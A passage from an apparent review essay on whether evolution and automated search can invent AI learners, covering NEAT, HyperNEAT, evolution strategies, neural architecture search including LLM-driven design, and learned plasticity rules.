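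Byrnes is less convincing when he says that people directly invented every learning algorithm anyone has heard of. The recurrent networks that learned to play slot machines in 2016 used a procedure no person had written, though only on small problems. Several commenters also cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could pick up a task from a few examples in its input while its weights stayed fixed. Byrnes replied that this is the wrong sort of learning for general intelligence. He thinks temporary activity in the network can combine ideas the model already has, but learning many new ideas that build on one another, as in linear algebra, requires lasting changes to the weights. His critics saw no reason why a large external memory could not serve the same purpose, or why an outer loop could not also learn a rule for changing the network's weights.

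The critics have the stronger argument on the run-time penalty. One suggested choosing an architecture that suits the fastest available hardware and letting the search learn to use it. This critic expected a slowdown well under tenfold for almost any algorithm people care about, but agreed that weak progress in meta-learning was a reason to expect the fully automated route to take longer. It might need perhaps 10³³ operations, where 10²⁸ might once have seemed enough. The higher figure is still a hundred million times smaller than Cotra's for evolution, and ten million times larger than that for a typical Claude model of 2026.

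Byrnes's point about information is harder to dismiss, and biology suggests how much information it takes to specify a learner. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex alone has more than 100 trillion synapses, so nearly everything a person knows has to come from learning within a lifetime. Evolution's recipe for a learner is compact by comparison, but a gigabyte is still 8 billion bits. Although only part of the genome concerns the brain, an outer loop that gained 10 bits a month would never accumulate enough. Either people supply most of the recipe, as Byrnes expects, or the outer loop has to learn far more from each trial. Gradients can help, since they give a direction for every adjustable number at once, and so can starting with tasks that take seconds instead of months.

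## Evolved neural networks and compact genetic encodings

Neuroevolution applies mutation and selection to neural networks. A program creates a population of networks, scores each one on a task, and fills the next generation with altered copies of the best. This requires only the scores, not a gradient. Researchers have been doing this since at least the early 1990s, so we have a long record of what selection can produce on ordinary computers, with populations of hundreds or thousands instead of evolution's 10²¹.

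### NEAT: growing a network from almost nothing

In most early systems, people fixed the shape of the network and evolution adjusted only its weights. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) presented NEAT, which evolves the shape as well. A NEAT genome is a list of connections. For each connection, it records the two neurons joined, the weight, whether the connection is switched on, and a serial number.

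Every network in the first generation has its inputs connected directly to its outputs, with no neurons in between. Most mutations only change weights, but two rarer kinds add structure. One connects two previously unconnected neurons. The other inserts a new neuron C into an existing connection from A to B. It switches off the old connection, then adds one from A to C with a weight of 1 and one from C to B with the old weight. B receives almost the same signal as before, so the new neuron does little damage before later mutations make it useful.

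NEAT uses the serial numbers to cross two parents. Suppose two networks both solve a task using hidden neurons A, B and C, but one genome lists them as A, B, C and the other as C, B, A. If a child takes the first gene from the second parent and the rest from the first, it gets C, B, C and loses A. With n hidden neurons there are n! equivalent orderings, and the problem gets worse when networks differ in size. NEAT therefore gives each new connection the next number from a global counter, and descendants keep that number. Two genes with the same number come from the same original mutation, so the program can line them up without analyzing what the networks do. The child takes each matching gene from either parent at random and the unmatched ones from the fitter parent.

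Even a harmless new neuron rarely helps at once, and a network that carries one would usually lose to smaller rivals whose weights evolution has already tuned. NEAT protects such networks by dividing the population into species. The distance between two genomes is

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W,

where E counts the unmatched genes newer than anything in the other genome, D counts the other unmatched genes, W is the average difference in weight between matching genes, and N corrects for genome size (it can be 1 for small genomes). With the usual settings of c₁ = c₂ = 1 and c₃ = 0.4, two small networks with E = 1, D = 2 and W = 0.5 are 3.2 apart. The threshold is 3.0, so they belong to different species. Each network's score is divided by the number of members in its species, which stops one successful design from taking over and gives new designs some generations to improve.

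Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on a cart that has to keep two hinged poles upright by moving back and forth. When the network could not sense how fast anything was moving, and so had to work it out from memory, NEAT needed 33,184 trial networks on average. The best earlier method with a fixed shape needed 169,466, and an earlier method that also evolved structure needed 840,000. In the easier version with speeds supplied, NEAT did no better than the fixed-shape method (3,600 trials to 3,800, a difference that could be chance). They used this easier version to find out which parts of NEAT mattered:

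| Version of NEAT | Average trials when it succeeded | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3,600 | 0% |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0% |
| Random starting shapes | 23,033 | 5% |
| No species (and random starting shapes) | 25,600 | 25% |
| No growth (ten hidden neurons throughout) | 30,239 | 80% |

Crossover contributed least, although the serial numbers were invented to make it work. Starting with small networks and growing them mattered much more, because a small network has few weights to search. But the winning networks in this test had at most four hidden neurons, and NEAT's genome needs a separate entry for every connection, which is impractical for a network the size of a brain.

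### HyperNEAT: a formula for the weights

An indirect encoding replaces the list of connections with a compact description that generates them. *A Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci, 2009) applied one such method, HyperNEAT, to visual discrimination and food gathering, and produced working networks with over eight million connections. HyperNEAT's genome is a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network, whose nodes compute functions such as sines and bell curves. People lay out the neurons of the large network in space. For each pair of neurons, the program feeds both sets of coordinates into the small network, which outputs the weight of the connection between them. NEAT evolves the small network, which is used only to generate the large network that performs the task.

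Take a row of five input neurons at positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, facing a row of five output neurons at the same positions. Let the genome be a single bell-curve node that receives the input position x₁ with weight −1 and the output position x₂ with weight +1, so that the connection weight is

w = exp(−(x₂ − x₁)²).

Neurons directly opposite each other get a weight of 1, those one step apart get 0.37, and those two steps apart get 0.02. Two numbers in the genome set all 25 weights, and they would set a million if each row had a thousand neurons. Every output neuron weights nearby inputs in the same way, because the formula depends only on the distance between the two positions. This is a simple form of convolution, one of the building blocks that Clune expects an outer loop to discover. Mutations also act on the whole pattern. If both numbers double, every weight between neurons one step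 apart falls from 0.37 to 0.02, so each output neuron responds almost entirely to the input opposite it.

Suppose that the sensor at position 1 was installed backwards, so that its connection to the opposite output should be −1 while all other weights stay the same. With a direct encoding, one mutation can correct this weight. The pattern-producing network would need extra nodes to produce a narrow dip at exactly x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, and a partly evolved dip is likely to disrupt the weights around it.

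*On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity* (Clune, Stanley and colleagues, 2011) compared HyperNEAT, an indirect encoding, with a direct encoding on problems of varying regularity. In the simplest test, evolution had to reproduce a target network of 81 weights, some sharing one value and the rest random. When 90% of the weights shared a value, HyperNEAT set all of them to that value within a few generations, but failed to correct the other 10% over hundreds more. By the end of the runs, the direct encoding tied with HyperNEAT at 90%, had higher error when all the weights were the same, and had lower error on every less regular version.

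HyperNEAT did better when the task was to make a simulated four-legged robot walk. The robot's legs are near copies of one another, and some of the best genomes used as few as 26 links to specify 800 connections. Mutations to these genomes could change all four legs together. Among offspring produced by mutation alone, 5.8% of HyperNEAT's scored more than twenty times as high as their parents, compared with under 0.4% for either of two direct encodings. The score grew exponentially with the square of the distance walked, so these offspring did not walk twenty times as far. HyperNEAT's advantage shrank when Clune and colleagues gave some joints small, fixed errors. They then tried a hybrid that ran HyperNEAT first, then let evolution change each weight separately. The hybrid beat HyperNEAT by 5% with no faulty joints and by 64% with eight.

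The hybrid needed people to choose when to switch. In *Improving HybrID*, Helms and Clune (2017) removed that choice in one version by evolving the pattern and a separate correction for each weight at the same time. But the corrections bring back one entry per connection, so the genome again grows with the network. Clune and colleagues suggested that in nature, learning during the animal's lifetime may make these corrections. The genome would then supply the regular layout, and experience would supply the exceptions. An AI-GA needs this same division between its outer and inner loops. HyperNEAT also depends on people to arrange the neurons sensibly. When the researchers reordered the robot's legs in the input grid, the evolved gaits tended to group legs that were now neighbors.

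Shuvaev and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, approached the same problem from neuroscience. The bottleneck is the genome, which is small but must pass on the complex abilities that many animals have at birth. They trained a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a much larger one. This compressed several standard networks by orders of magnitude, and the regenerated networks could perform almost as well before any further training as the fully trained originals. On harder problems, the compressed description also gave a better start on new tasks. These results are good evidence that a short description can hold useful innate skill, but they don't show that evolution would find it, since the experiments used gradient descent rather than mutation and selection.

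### The large tests of 2017

By 2017, reinforcement learning with deep networks could play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, and two teams asked whether evolution could do it too. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, worked at OpenAI. Their method keeps one set of weights θ, tries out n randomly altered copies, and moves θ toward the alterations that scored well:

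θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ.

Here εᵢ is the random alteration in copy i, σ sets its size, Fᵢ is that copy's score, and α is the learning rate. Suppose a network has one weight, w, its score is −(w − 3)², and the search starts at w = 0 with σ = 1. A copy at w = 1 scores −4 and a copy at w = −1 scores −16. The formula gives ½(−4 × 1 + −16 × −1) = 6, which is the slope of the score at w = 0. Evolution strategies therefore estimate a gradient from scores alone.

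The method suits large numbers of processors. If they all share the random seeds that generated the alterations, each has to send the others only its score, a single number. With 1,440 parallel workers, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in under ten minutes. On Atari, an hour of training used about as much computation as a published one-day run of A3C, a leading reinforcement learning algorithm of the time, and gave better results on 23 games and worse on 28. The method needed three to ten times as much game experience to match A3C, but it saved about two thirds of the computation by not calculating gradients or training the network to predict future rewards.

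People had designed the networks. On some games, random changes to DeepMind's standard Atari network tended to produce players that pressed the same button whatever happened. Salimans and colleagues got good results on most games only after adding a technique that rescales the signals inside the network, which made the altered copies behave differently enough from one another for selection to work.

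*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017), from Uber, went further and dropped the gradient estimate. Its genetic algorithm scored a population of 1,000 networks, kept the best as parents, added random noise to copies of them, and carried the single best network over unchanged. It used no crossover or species. The networks had over four million weights in a fixed architecture borrowed from DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing system. Across 13 games, the genetic algorithm, DQN and evolution strategies each had the best score on three, and A3C had the best on four. A run took about four hours on one desktop computer with four graphics processors, or one hour on 720 processor cores. DQN took seven to ten days, although it saw only a fifth as many frames.

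Some of this success reflects how easy the games were. On Skiing and Venture, the best network in the first generation beat a fully trained DQN. Choosing the best of many random networks, without evolution, beat DQN on 3 of the 13 games and A3C on 6. At Byrnes's rate of about 10 bits per round of selection, the 348 to 1,834 generations of these runs contributed at most about 18,000 bits to a network of four million weights, so playing these games at DQN's level evidently takes very little information.

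The same arithmetic explains how Such and colleagues could store each network in 8,000 to 50,000 times less space than its weights, by listing the random seeds behind its successive mutations. But this works only for networks that evolved in this way, and unlike HyperNEAT's encoding, the list contains no pattern that could be reused for a second leg or a larger grid.

Their most interesting experiment for the open-ended approach used a maze in which the direct route toward the goal leads into a trap. DQN, A3C, evolution strategies and the ordinary genetic algorithm all failed to reach the goal. Novelty search succeeded by ignoring the reward and selecting networks whose behavior differed most from that of the current population and an archive of earlier behavior. However, people had to decide how to measure differences in behavior.

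### Why gradient descent kept its lead

None of this replaced gradient descent in supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers. In that setting, backpropagation calculates how the error depends on every weight, using roughly as much computation as two extra passes through the network, while a trial in an evolution strategy returns only one number, however many weights the network has.

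Evolution strategies fall further behind backpropagation as networks grow. If an evolution strategy averages n small random changes to d weights, the cosine of the angle between its estimate and the true gradient is about √(n/(n + d)). With 1,000 changes and four million weights, that is 0.016, so less than 2% of the step's length lies along the true gradient and the rest is noise. Backpropagation computes the exact gradient for the same examples in one forward and backward pass.

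Most of this advantage disappears in reinforcement learning. An Atari game is not differentiable, so the standard algorithms also have to estimate the gradient from trial and error. Their estimates get noisier as episodes get longer, because any of thousands of actions might have earned the final score. The noise in an evolution strategy's estimate does not depend on the number of actions. Following the reward can also trap a search in a local optimum, as in the maze, whereas Such and colleagues note that supervised training of deep networks often has little trouble with local optima.

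The noise matters less than the formula suggests when most directions have no effect on the score. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which every input appears twice, which doubles the number of weights without making the problem harder. The difficulty depends on how many independent things have to be right, and a network that has already learned most of what it needs may have few left to learn.

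### Evolution strategies for language models

That probably explains how evolution strategies came to work on language models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used them to fine-tune all the weights of models with billions of parameters, which they describe as the first success of its kind. They argue that the method is a serious alternative to reinforcement learning for fine-tuning. Gradient descent had already trained these models on large amounts of human text, and people had designed their architecture.

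Size also creates a practical problem. One weight matrix in a large model might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so each altered copy needs nearly 17 million random numbers for that matrix alone. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes a method called EGGROLL that builds each alteration by multiplying two thin matrices. In the thinnest case, these are a column and a row of 4,096 numbers each, or 8,192 in total. The program never has to write out the full alteration, because it can multiply the layer's input by one thin matrix and then by the other. Each alteration can change the weights only in a very restricted way, but the update combines many of them, and with enough copies it can change the matrix in any direction.

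Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that the restriction adds very little sampling noise. In a simplified model of the network, the thinnest alterations to a matrix 4,096 wide produce only 0.098% more noise than full ones. They also developed a variant that scores each alteration once instead of testing it together with its mirror image. Given the same running time on fourteen fine-tuning problems, with models of up to 14 billion parameters, the variant did significantly better than EGGROLL on eleven and significantly worse on none. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) uses EGGROLL on networks whose neurons communicate in all-or-nothing pulses. The method suits these networks better than it suits language models, because the pulses have no useful derivative and backpropagation can't handle them without approximations.

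### Does evolution build cleaner networks?

Two networks can give the same answers and still be organized differently inside. Akarsh Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that gradient descent toward a fixed objective tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured when the network stores one idea as several disconnected pieces, and entangled when behaviors that should be independent interfere with each other. If they are right, larger models with better scores may still have poor internal structure, which could make it harder for them to generalize or keep learning.

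Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should reproduce. Each picture was the output of a pattern-producing network like HyperNEAT's, which takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its color. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train networks to draw the same pictures, then compared the internal structure of the evolved and trained networks. One weight in an evolved network could control one meaningful feature, such as how far a skull's mouth opened, whereas changing a weight in a trained network tended to distort the picture in arbitrary ways.

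The contrast is striking, but it rests on a few small networks that each draw one picture, and it has several possible causes. The evolved networks grew gradually through a series of simpler pictures, while the trained ones had to match a finished picture from the start. People also chose the parents in every generation. Someone who likes a symmetrical face will favor networks that treat both halves alike, so the tidy structure may come partly from human taste, which an automated open-ended search would lack. A fairer test would vary one factor at a time, for instance by training a network with gradient descent on the whole sequence of ancestral pictures. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the hypothesis in causal terms, as the claim that two networks can agree on everything observed but differ once someone intervenes on them. Ordinary benchmarks would miss this difference,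 so the lack of visible damage in large models is not strong evidence against the hypothesis.

### Skills, not learners

The main limitation of all these experiments, for Clune's thesis, is that they evolved skills directly rather than systems that could learn them. The pole balancers, walkers and Atari players had fixed weights while they performed. Evolution was doing the job that gradient descent does in ordinary training, and it is usually worse at that job when a gradient is available. An AI-GA would instead use evolution to find learners. A learner's quality can be measured only after it has learned, often over a very long episode, and many of the choices in its design, such as whether to add a neuron, are discrete and have no gradient. Evolutionary methods did comparatively well under these conditions.

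The experiments therefore make evolution a credible candidate for the outer loop, but they do not show that it could invent a general learner. NEAT came closest to inventing a design, and its networks had only a handful of neurons. In the tests with millions or billions of weights, people had already designed the architecture, and the language models had gained most of their knowledge through gradient descent.

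## Automated search for network architectures

NEAT grew networks one neuron at a time, and the networks it produced stayed small. Neural architecture search, which became popular in the late 2010s, works with whole layers and the connections between them, and uses gradient descent to train the weights. It is the most direct form of the first pillar. In 2019, Clune cited its record results in image recognition as evidence that automation was moving from features to network design.

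### AmoebaNet

AmoebaNet set those records. It is an image classifier that Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) evolved at Google and described in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*. They used the search space of an earlier system, NASNet, in which every network is a stack of small modules called cells. Normal cells preserve the size of the image, and reduction cells shrink it. All the normal cells in a network share one design, as do all the reduction cells, so the search has to find only two designs.

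A cell starts with two signals, the outputs of the two cells before it, and adds five more. For each new signal, the search picks two existing ones, applies one of eight operations to each, and sums the results. The operations are all standard in image networks, such as convolutions of several sizes. There are two signals to pick from at the first step and six at the fifth, so there are (2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6)² × 8¹⁰ ways to fill in one cell, and about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to fill in both, though some of these describe the same network. People set everything else, including the number of cells and their width.

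The population held 100 trained networks. In each cycle the program drew 25 at random, copied the most accurate one, and usually made one change to the copy, either swapping an operation or rerouting an input. It trained the copy briefly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, and added it to the population. Then it discarded the oldest network, regardless of its accuracy.

Evolutionary programs more often discard the worst networks than the oldest. But training results depend partly on luck, and a network that scored well by luck could then stay in the population for the whole run and leave many descendants. If the program discards the oldest instead, a design can last only by being copied, and each copy has to do well again when the program trains it from scratch. In smaller experiments, discarding the oldest usually gave better results.

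One run trained 20,000 networks on 450 graphics processors in about a week. Real and colleagues then built larger networks from the best cells and trained them on ImageNet. The top prediction of an AmoebaNet with 87 million parameters was correct for 82.8% of images. Among networks of similar size, NASNet, whose cells came from a search by reinforcement learning, had reached 82.7%, and the best hand-designed network in the comparison had reached 81.5%. Enlarging AmoebaNet to 469 million parameters raised its accuracy to a record 83.9%, a gain nearly as large as the smaller version's lead over the hand-designed network.

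### How much did the search contribute?

Real and colleagues had found that evolution outperformed random search. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, objected that such comparisons put random search at a disadvantage by giving every random design the full training schedule. They tried two ways to judge designs with less computation. Early stopping trains many designs briefly and continues with only the best quarter at each stage. Weight sharing trains one set of weights for the whole search space, updating at each step only the weights that one randomly chosen design uses. The program can then score thousands of designs with the shared weights and fully train only the most promising.

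The strongest comparable rival was DARTS, which blends all the possible operations at each point and uses gradient descent to learn how much of each to include. The results on CIFAR-10 were close:

| Method | Average error | Search cost (processor-days) |
|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet-B, evolved in a larger search space | 2.55% | 3,150 |
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 10 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 9.7 |
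| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 9 |
| Earlier random baseline (24 designs) | 3.29% | 4 |

Evolution stayed ahead but used over 300 times as much computation. At predicting the next word, random search with shared weights did slightly better than DARTS in one run and slightly worse in another, and a hand-designed network did better than both. Li and Talwalkar also checked twelve recent papers from the main conferences and found that none came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

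Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, showed why random search does so well. They fully trained 214 random designs from DARTS's cell-based search space, and every one scored between 96.2% and 97.6% on CIFAR-10. They also compared eight search methods with the average random design from each method's own space. The largest gain on CIFAR-10 was 0.7 points, and on other image datasets several methods did worse than the average random design. Better training techniques raised the accuracy of random designs by more than 3 points, while replacing the usual operations with cruder ones lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points. Yang and colleagues concluded that the human-designed layout mattered more than the operations the search selected.

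*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends reporting how well random architectures from the same search space perform. Random search still often matches or outperforms structured methods on a fixed budget, according to *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026).

All this weakens AmoebaNet as evidence for Clune's trend. The search found a network that beat the hand-designed ones of its day, but people had built a search space in which almost every design was good. The search also didn't have to discover convolution, which was on the list of operations from the start.

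The trend has not reached the overall design of language models either. In September 2026 Sakana AI (2026), a Japanese company whose chief technology officer, Llion Jones, is one of the transformer's inventors, still described the current paradigm as scaling up the transformer, an architecture that people designed in 2017. The blog essay *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a survey of the ten best models on every major benchmark that found only transformers. The survey result does not show whether a company used automated search to choose parts inside its transformer. In image recognition, one product of search proved useful in practice. AmoebaNet-D, whose design people had finished by hand, won a Stanford competition for the cheapest training on ImageNet.

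A search has to test small models, and their ranking may not hold for large ones. When Yang and colleagues retrained 32 designs with a different number of cells, some moved as many as 18 places in the ranking.

### AutoML-Zero: starting from arithmetic

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed nearly all of the human design from the search space. Its search evolved complete learning programs, including the learning rule, so it belongs partly to the second pillar. The 65 building blocks are mostly operations taught by the end of high school, such as adding, multiplying a vector by a matrix, taking a sine or drawing a random number. They include no derivatives or machine-learning concepts.

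Each program has three functions that share a small memory. Setup runs once and can fill the memory with starting values. For each training example, Predict receives the input and outputs an answer, then Learn receives the correct answer and may change anything in memory. The evaluator then runs Predict alone on new examples and measures the error. The program need not contain a neural network. Evolution starts from programs with no instructions and randomly inserts, removes or alters instructions, again discarding the oldest program in each cycle.

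Good programs are extremely rare in this space. Real and colleagues measured how rare they are for linear regression, where a learner has to find the weights of a simple sum. Even when they allowed only the operations a solution needs and fixed the length of each function in advance, just one random program in 10⁷ beat the standard method. For other tasks almost as simple, it was one in 10¹². Evolution found solutions to linear regression five times as often as random search, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder.

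They then used small neural networks with random weights to generate the training data. When evolution had only one such network to imitate, it wrote that network's weights directly into the program. When it had to do well on 100 different networks, no fixed set of weights would work, so it produced a program that learned them. This contrast illustrates meta-learning unusually well. The program that learned its weights had 14 instructions and amounted to a two-layer network trained by backpropagation, though its rule for the second layer was only approximate because it used whether each hidden neuron was active, not how active it was.

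For this result the researchers had limited the operations to those found in two-layer networks. In the main experiment they allowed nearly the whole list, and the programs had to tell apart two kinds of object in shrunken CIFAR-10 images. The evolved program beat a conventional two-layer network in 13 of 20 runs. On the full-size images, the best evolved program scored 84.1%, against 82.2% for the two-layer network and 77.7% for a linear classifier. It used several known techniques that evolution had rediscovered, including adding noise to the input, rescaling the gradient to a fixed length, and combining the weights from all stages of training. Evolution also adapted programs to the number of training steps, introducing a shrinking learning rate in 30 of 30 runs when there were few steps, compared with 3 of 30 when there were more.

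People already had these techniques, and the programs were far behind the networks of their time. The search space could not express convolution. It also had no loops, so evolution would have had to discover each layer of a deep network separately. People also had to clean up the results. An evolved program might set its learning rate to the square of an unrelated quantity because the two happened to agree on the training tasks, and somebody had to notice this before the program would work elsewhere.

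The search worked only because each trial took so little computation. Each processor core could test between 2,000 and 10,000 programs per second, so 10,000 cores could test around 10¹³ in five days, compared with AmoebaNet's 20,000 networks. Finding something that occurs once in 10¹² takes about 40 bits of information, in Byrnes's sense. A search can gather that much when trials last a fraction of a millisecond, but it would be hopeless if each trial meant training a modern network.

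### Language models as designers

A language model trained on the research literature offers a different way to narrow the search. It can write any architecture as code, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of operations, and it rarely wastes a trial on an architecture that makes no sense. The most publicized attempt, "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery" (2025), presented its system, ASI-Arch, as artificial superintelligence for AI research. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) have since revised the paper and given it a more sober title, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*.

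ASI-Arch searched for linear-attention architectures. A standard transformer compares each word with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size, which takes less computation but loses detail. In each round, language models picked one of the ten best designs so far, proposed a change, wrote the code, trained a small network, and analyzed the result for use in later rounds. The baseline was DeltaNet, a human-designed linear-attention network.

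The system ran 1,773 experiments on networks of 20 million parameters, and the project took about 20,000 processor-hours. Of these small networks, 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other checks. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 of them at 340 million parameters, counted 105 as state of the art, and trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The best of the five averaged 52.0% over 14 benchmarks, against 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. The abstract correctly describes the gain over DeltaNet as nearly three times Mamba2's, but both gains are small, at 0.97 and 0.34 points.

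The five designs trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. Because the researchers fixed the amount of training text, slower designs also used more computation. On the six benchmarks not used in the search, the five designs averaged a gain of only 0.29 points.

*ASI-Arch*, a project page by one of the authors, claims a "scaling law for automated scientific breakthroughs" because the number of successful designs rose almost linearly with the number of experiments. But a search that learned nothing and had a constant chance of beating DeltaNet would produce the same line. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports a search with the same 1,773 rounds and 105 successes, so it can hardly count as independent confirmation.

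*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by giving every model the same total computation. The AI team consisted of 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each with a written background in a different field and a private record of its past work. It started from a newer human design, Gated DeltaNet-2, whose memory is a matrix that returns different information for each query. The team trained and tested 63 candidates in 80 rounds.

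The winning network stores information in a matrix and in a second memory, a vector that contributes the same information to every query. When their combined prediction is wrong, the network corrects the vector first and then adjusts the matrix to fit the remaining error. One agent proposed the vector, and another, with a background in adaptive filtering, rescaled the correction. A later version corrected the matrix first, which improved word prediction but made the network worse at retrieving facts from its input. Because of this result, another agent reversed the order.

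At 1.3 billion parameters, the new design narrowly beat all three human-designed baselines in every category. It led the best of them by 0.6 points in common-sense reasoning, 0.4 in artificial retrieval tests and 0.2 in realistic ones. At 150 million parameters, the size used in the search, it had led by 4 points in artificial retrieval. People had fixed the network's depth and width, its other layers, the optimizer and the training data, so the search covered only one component. Within that limit it was good engineering, and it took 63 trials, compared with 20,000 for AmoebaNet.

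### Width against reach

That efficiency depends on starting from a good design and knowing what has worked before, as the language models did. About three quarters of ASI-Arch's small networks beat a strong baseline, while AutoML-Zero found one success in ten million designs on a task that students solve with a formula. Xu and colleagues asked a language model to trace where the ideas in each design came from. For the 105 best designs, it attributed 49% of the ideas to a library of about 100 human papers, 45% to analysis of earlier experiments and under 7% to original invention. The labels are rough, but they fit the designs, which mostly recombined familiar parts such as gates and convolutions.

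Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, criticize this approach because language models' proposals tend to follow a narrow set of patterns from their training data. In their system, an algorithm that favors diversity sets the broad direction, and the language model only fills in details. Liu and colleagues gave their agents different backgrounds for the same reason. Without the backgrounds, the search stopped improving after round 22 and gained about half as much on their combined score. This result is suggestive, but it seems to rest on one run with the backgrounds and one without.

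Another option is to retrain the designer on its own successes. Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *From Memorization to Creativity*, did this for 22 cycles and collected 455 image networks that were not in the original collection. However, their filter checked how much a design overlapped with earlier ones, and a new arrangement of old parts can pass such a test. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) describes a search that starts with no seed design and no hand-specified space, but a language model still writes the candidates, drawing on the literature it was trained on.

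*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) searches a wide space of designs and then a narrow one. A language model first proposes designs freely until they stop improving. The system then divides the best one into slots, each with several alternatives, and searches the combinations. This automates the construction of a good search space, which people had done for NASNet and DARTS. Yang and colleagues had found that the search space matters more than the search itself.

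## Networks that learn their own rules for changing connections

Byrnes's critics asked why an outer loop could not learn a rule for changing a network's weights, instead of leaving all the learning to the network's activity. Several groups have built networks with learned rules of this kind. Most of these networks replace gradient descent in the inner loop with a plasticity rule, a formula that changes each connection according to the activity of the two neurons it joins.

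Most such rules go back to Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them gets stronger. In the simplest version, the connection grows by the product of the two neurons' activities. This needs no error signal from elsewhere in the network, but it is unstable because a stronger connection makes the second neuron more active, which strengthens the connection further. Practical versions therefore add some decay or a cap. The rule also strengthens useless connections as readily as useful ones, a problem that an outer loop can help with.

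### Differentiable plasticity

Researchers had long used evolutionary algorithms to design small plastic networks. Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Differentiable plasticity*, showed that gradient descent could do the job for networks with millions of parameters. At any moment, the effective weight of a connection from neuron i to neuron j is

w + αH,

where w is a fixed weight, H is a trace of the two neurons' recent joint activity, and α is a plasticity coefficient that sets how much the trace counts. Neuron j multiplies each input by its effective weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the sum into the range −1 to 1 with the function tanh. The trace then changes:

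H ← (1 − η)H + ηxᵢxⱼ.

Here xⱼ is the current activity of neuron j, xᵢ is the activity of neuron i one step earlier, and η sets how fast new activity replaces old.

For example, a connection might have w = 0.1, α = 1 and η = 0.5, with its trace H starting at 0. If an outside input holds both neurons at 1 for two updates, H rises to 0.5 and then to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. The input to neuron j then disappears while neuron i stays at 1. The effective weight is 0.1 + 1 × 0.75 = 0.85, so neuron j takes the value tanh(0.85) = 0.69, which roughly restores the missing value. The trace falls to 0.72 because the restored value is weaker than the original. If the input had held neuron j at −1 instead, H would have reached −0.75 and neuron j would have taken the value −0.57. A connection with the same w, α and η can therefore recall either pattern.

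Only the activities and traces change within a lifetime, and every trace resets to 0 before the next lifetime. The outer loop sets w and α for each connection and one η for the whole network. It runs an episode, measures the error at the end, backpropagates it through every step, including the trace updates, and adjusts w, α and η.

The first experiment showed a network five random patterns, three times each. Every pattern had 1,000 elements, each either 1 or −1. The network then received one of the patterns with half its elements blanked out and had to fill them in. Each episode used new patterns, so the fixed weights could not store them. After about 200 episodes, the network got fewer than 1% of the elements wrong. The task suits plastic networks, and John Hopfield had designed one by hand in 1982 that could do it.

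Miconi and colleagues could not train an ordinary recurrent network to do this task, nor an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that protect its memory. They then reduced the task to two patterns of 50 elements and gave both networks 2,050 neurons. The ordinary network still failed. The LSTM solved the task imperfectly after about 500,000 episodes, while a plastic network with 51 neurons needed fewer than 2,000. Storage capacity probably explains much of the difference. A network of 1,001 neurons can store information in only 1,001 activities, but a plastic network of that size also has about a million connections, each with its own trace.

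Plastic networks also restored missing halves of photographs they had just seen. Giving each connection its own α worked better than sharing one across all connections, both here and in a maze with a hidden reward. The outer loop had evidently learned something about where plasticity helps. But on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, plasticity gave no advantage over MAML. After seeing one example of each of five new characters, the plastic network identified another drawing of one of them 98.3% of the time, compared with 98.7% for MAML.

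### Letting the network control its own plasticity

With a fixed η, the traces keep changing whether or not anything important is happening. Animal brains regulate plasticity with chemicals such as dopamine, a process called neuromodulation. Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, imitated this by replacing η with a signal M that the network itself computes at each step:

H ← H + Mxᵢxⱼ,

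with H capped at −1 and 1. When M is 0 the trace stays as it is, and when M is negative the change reverses. In a second version, joint activity first enters a short-lived trace, and M then controls how much of it passes into H. A reward can thus strengthen connections that were active shortly before it arrived.

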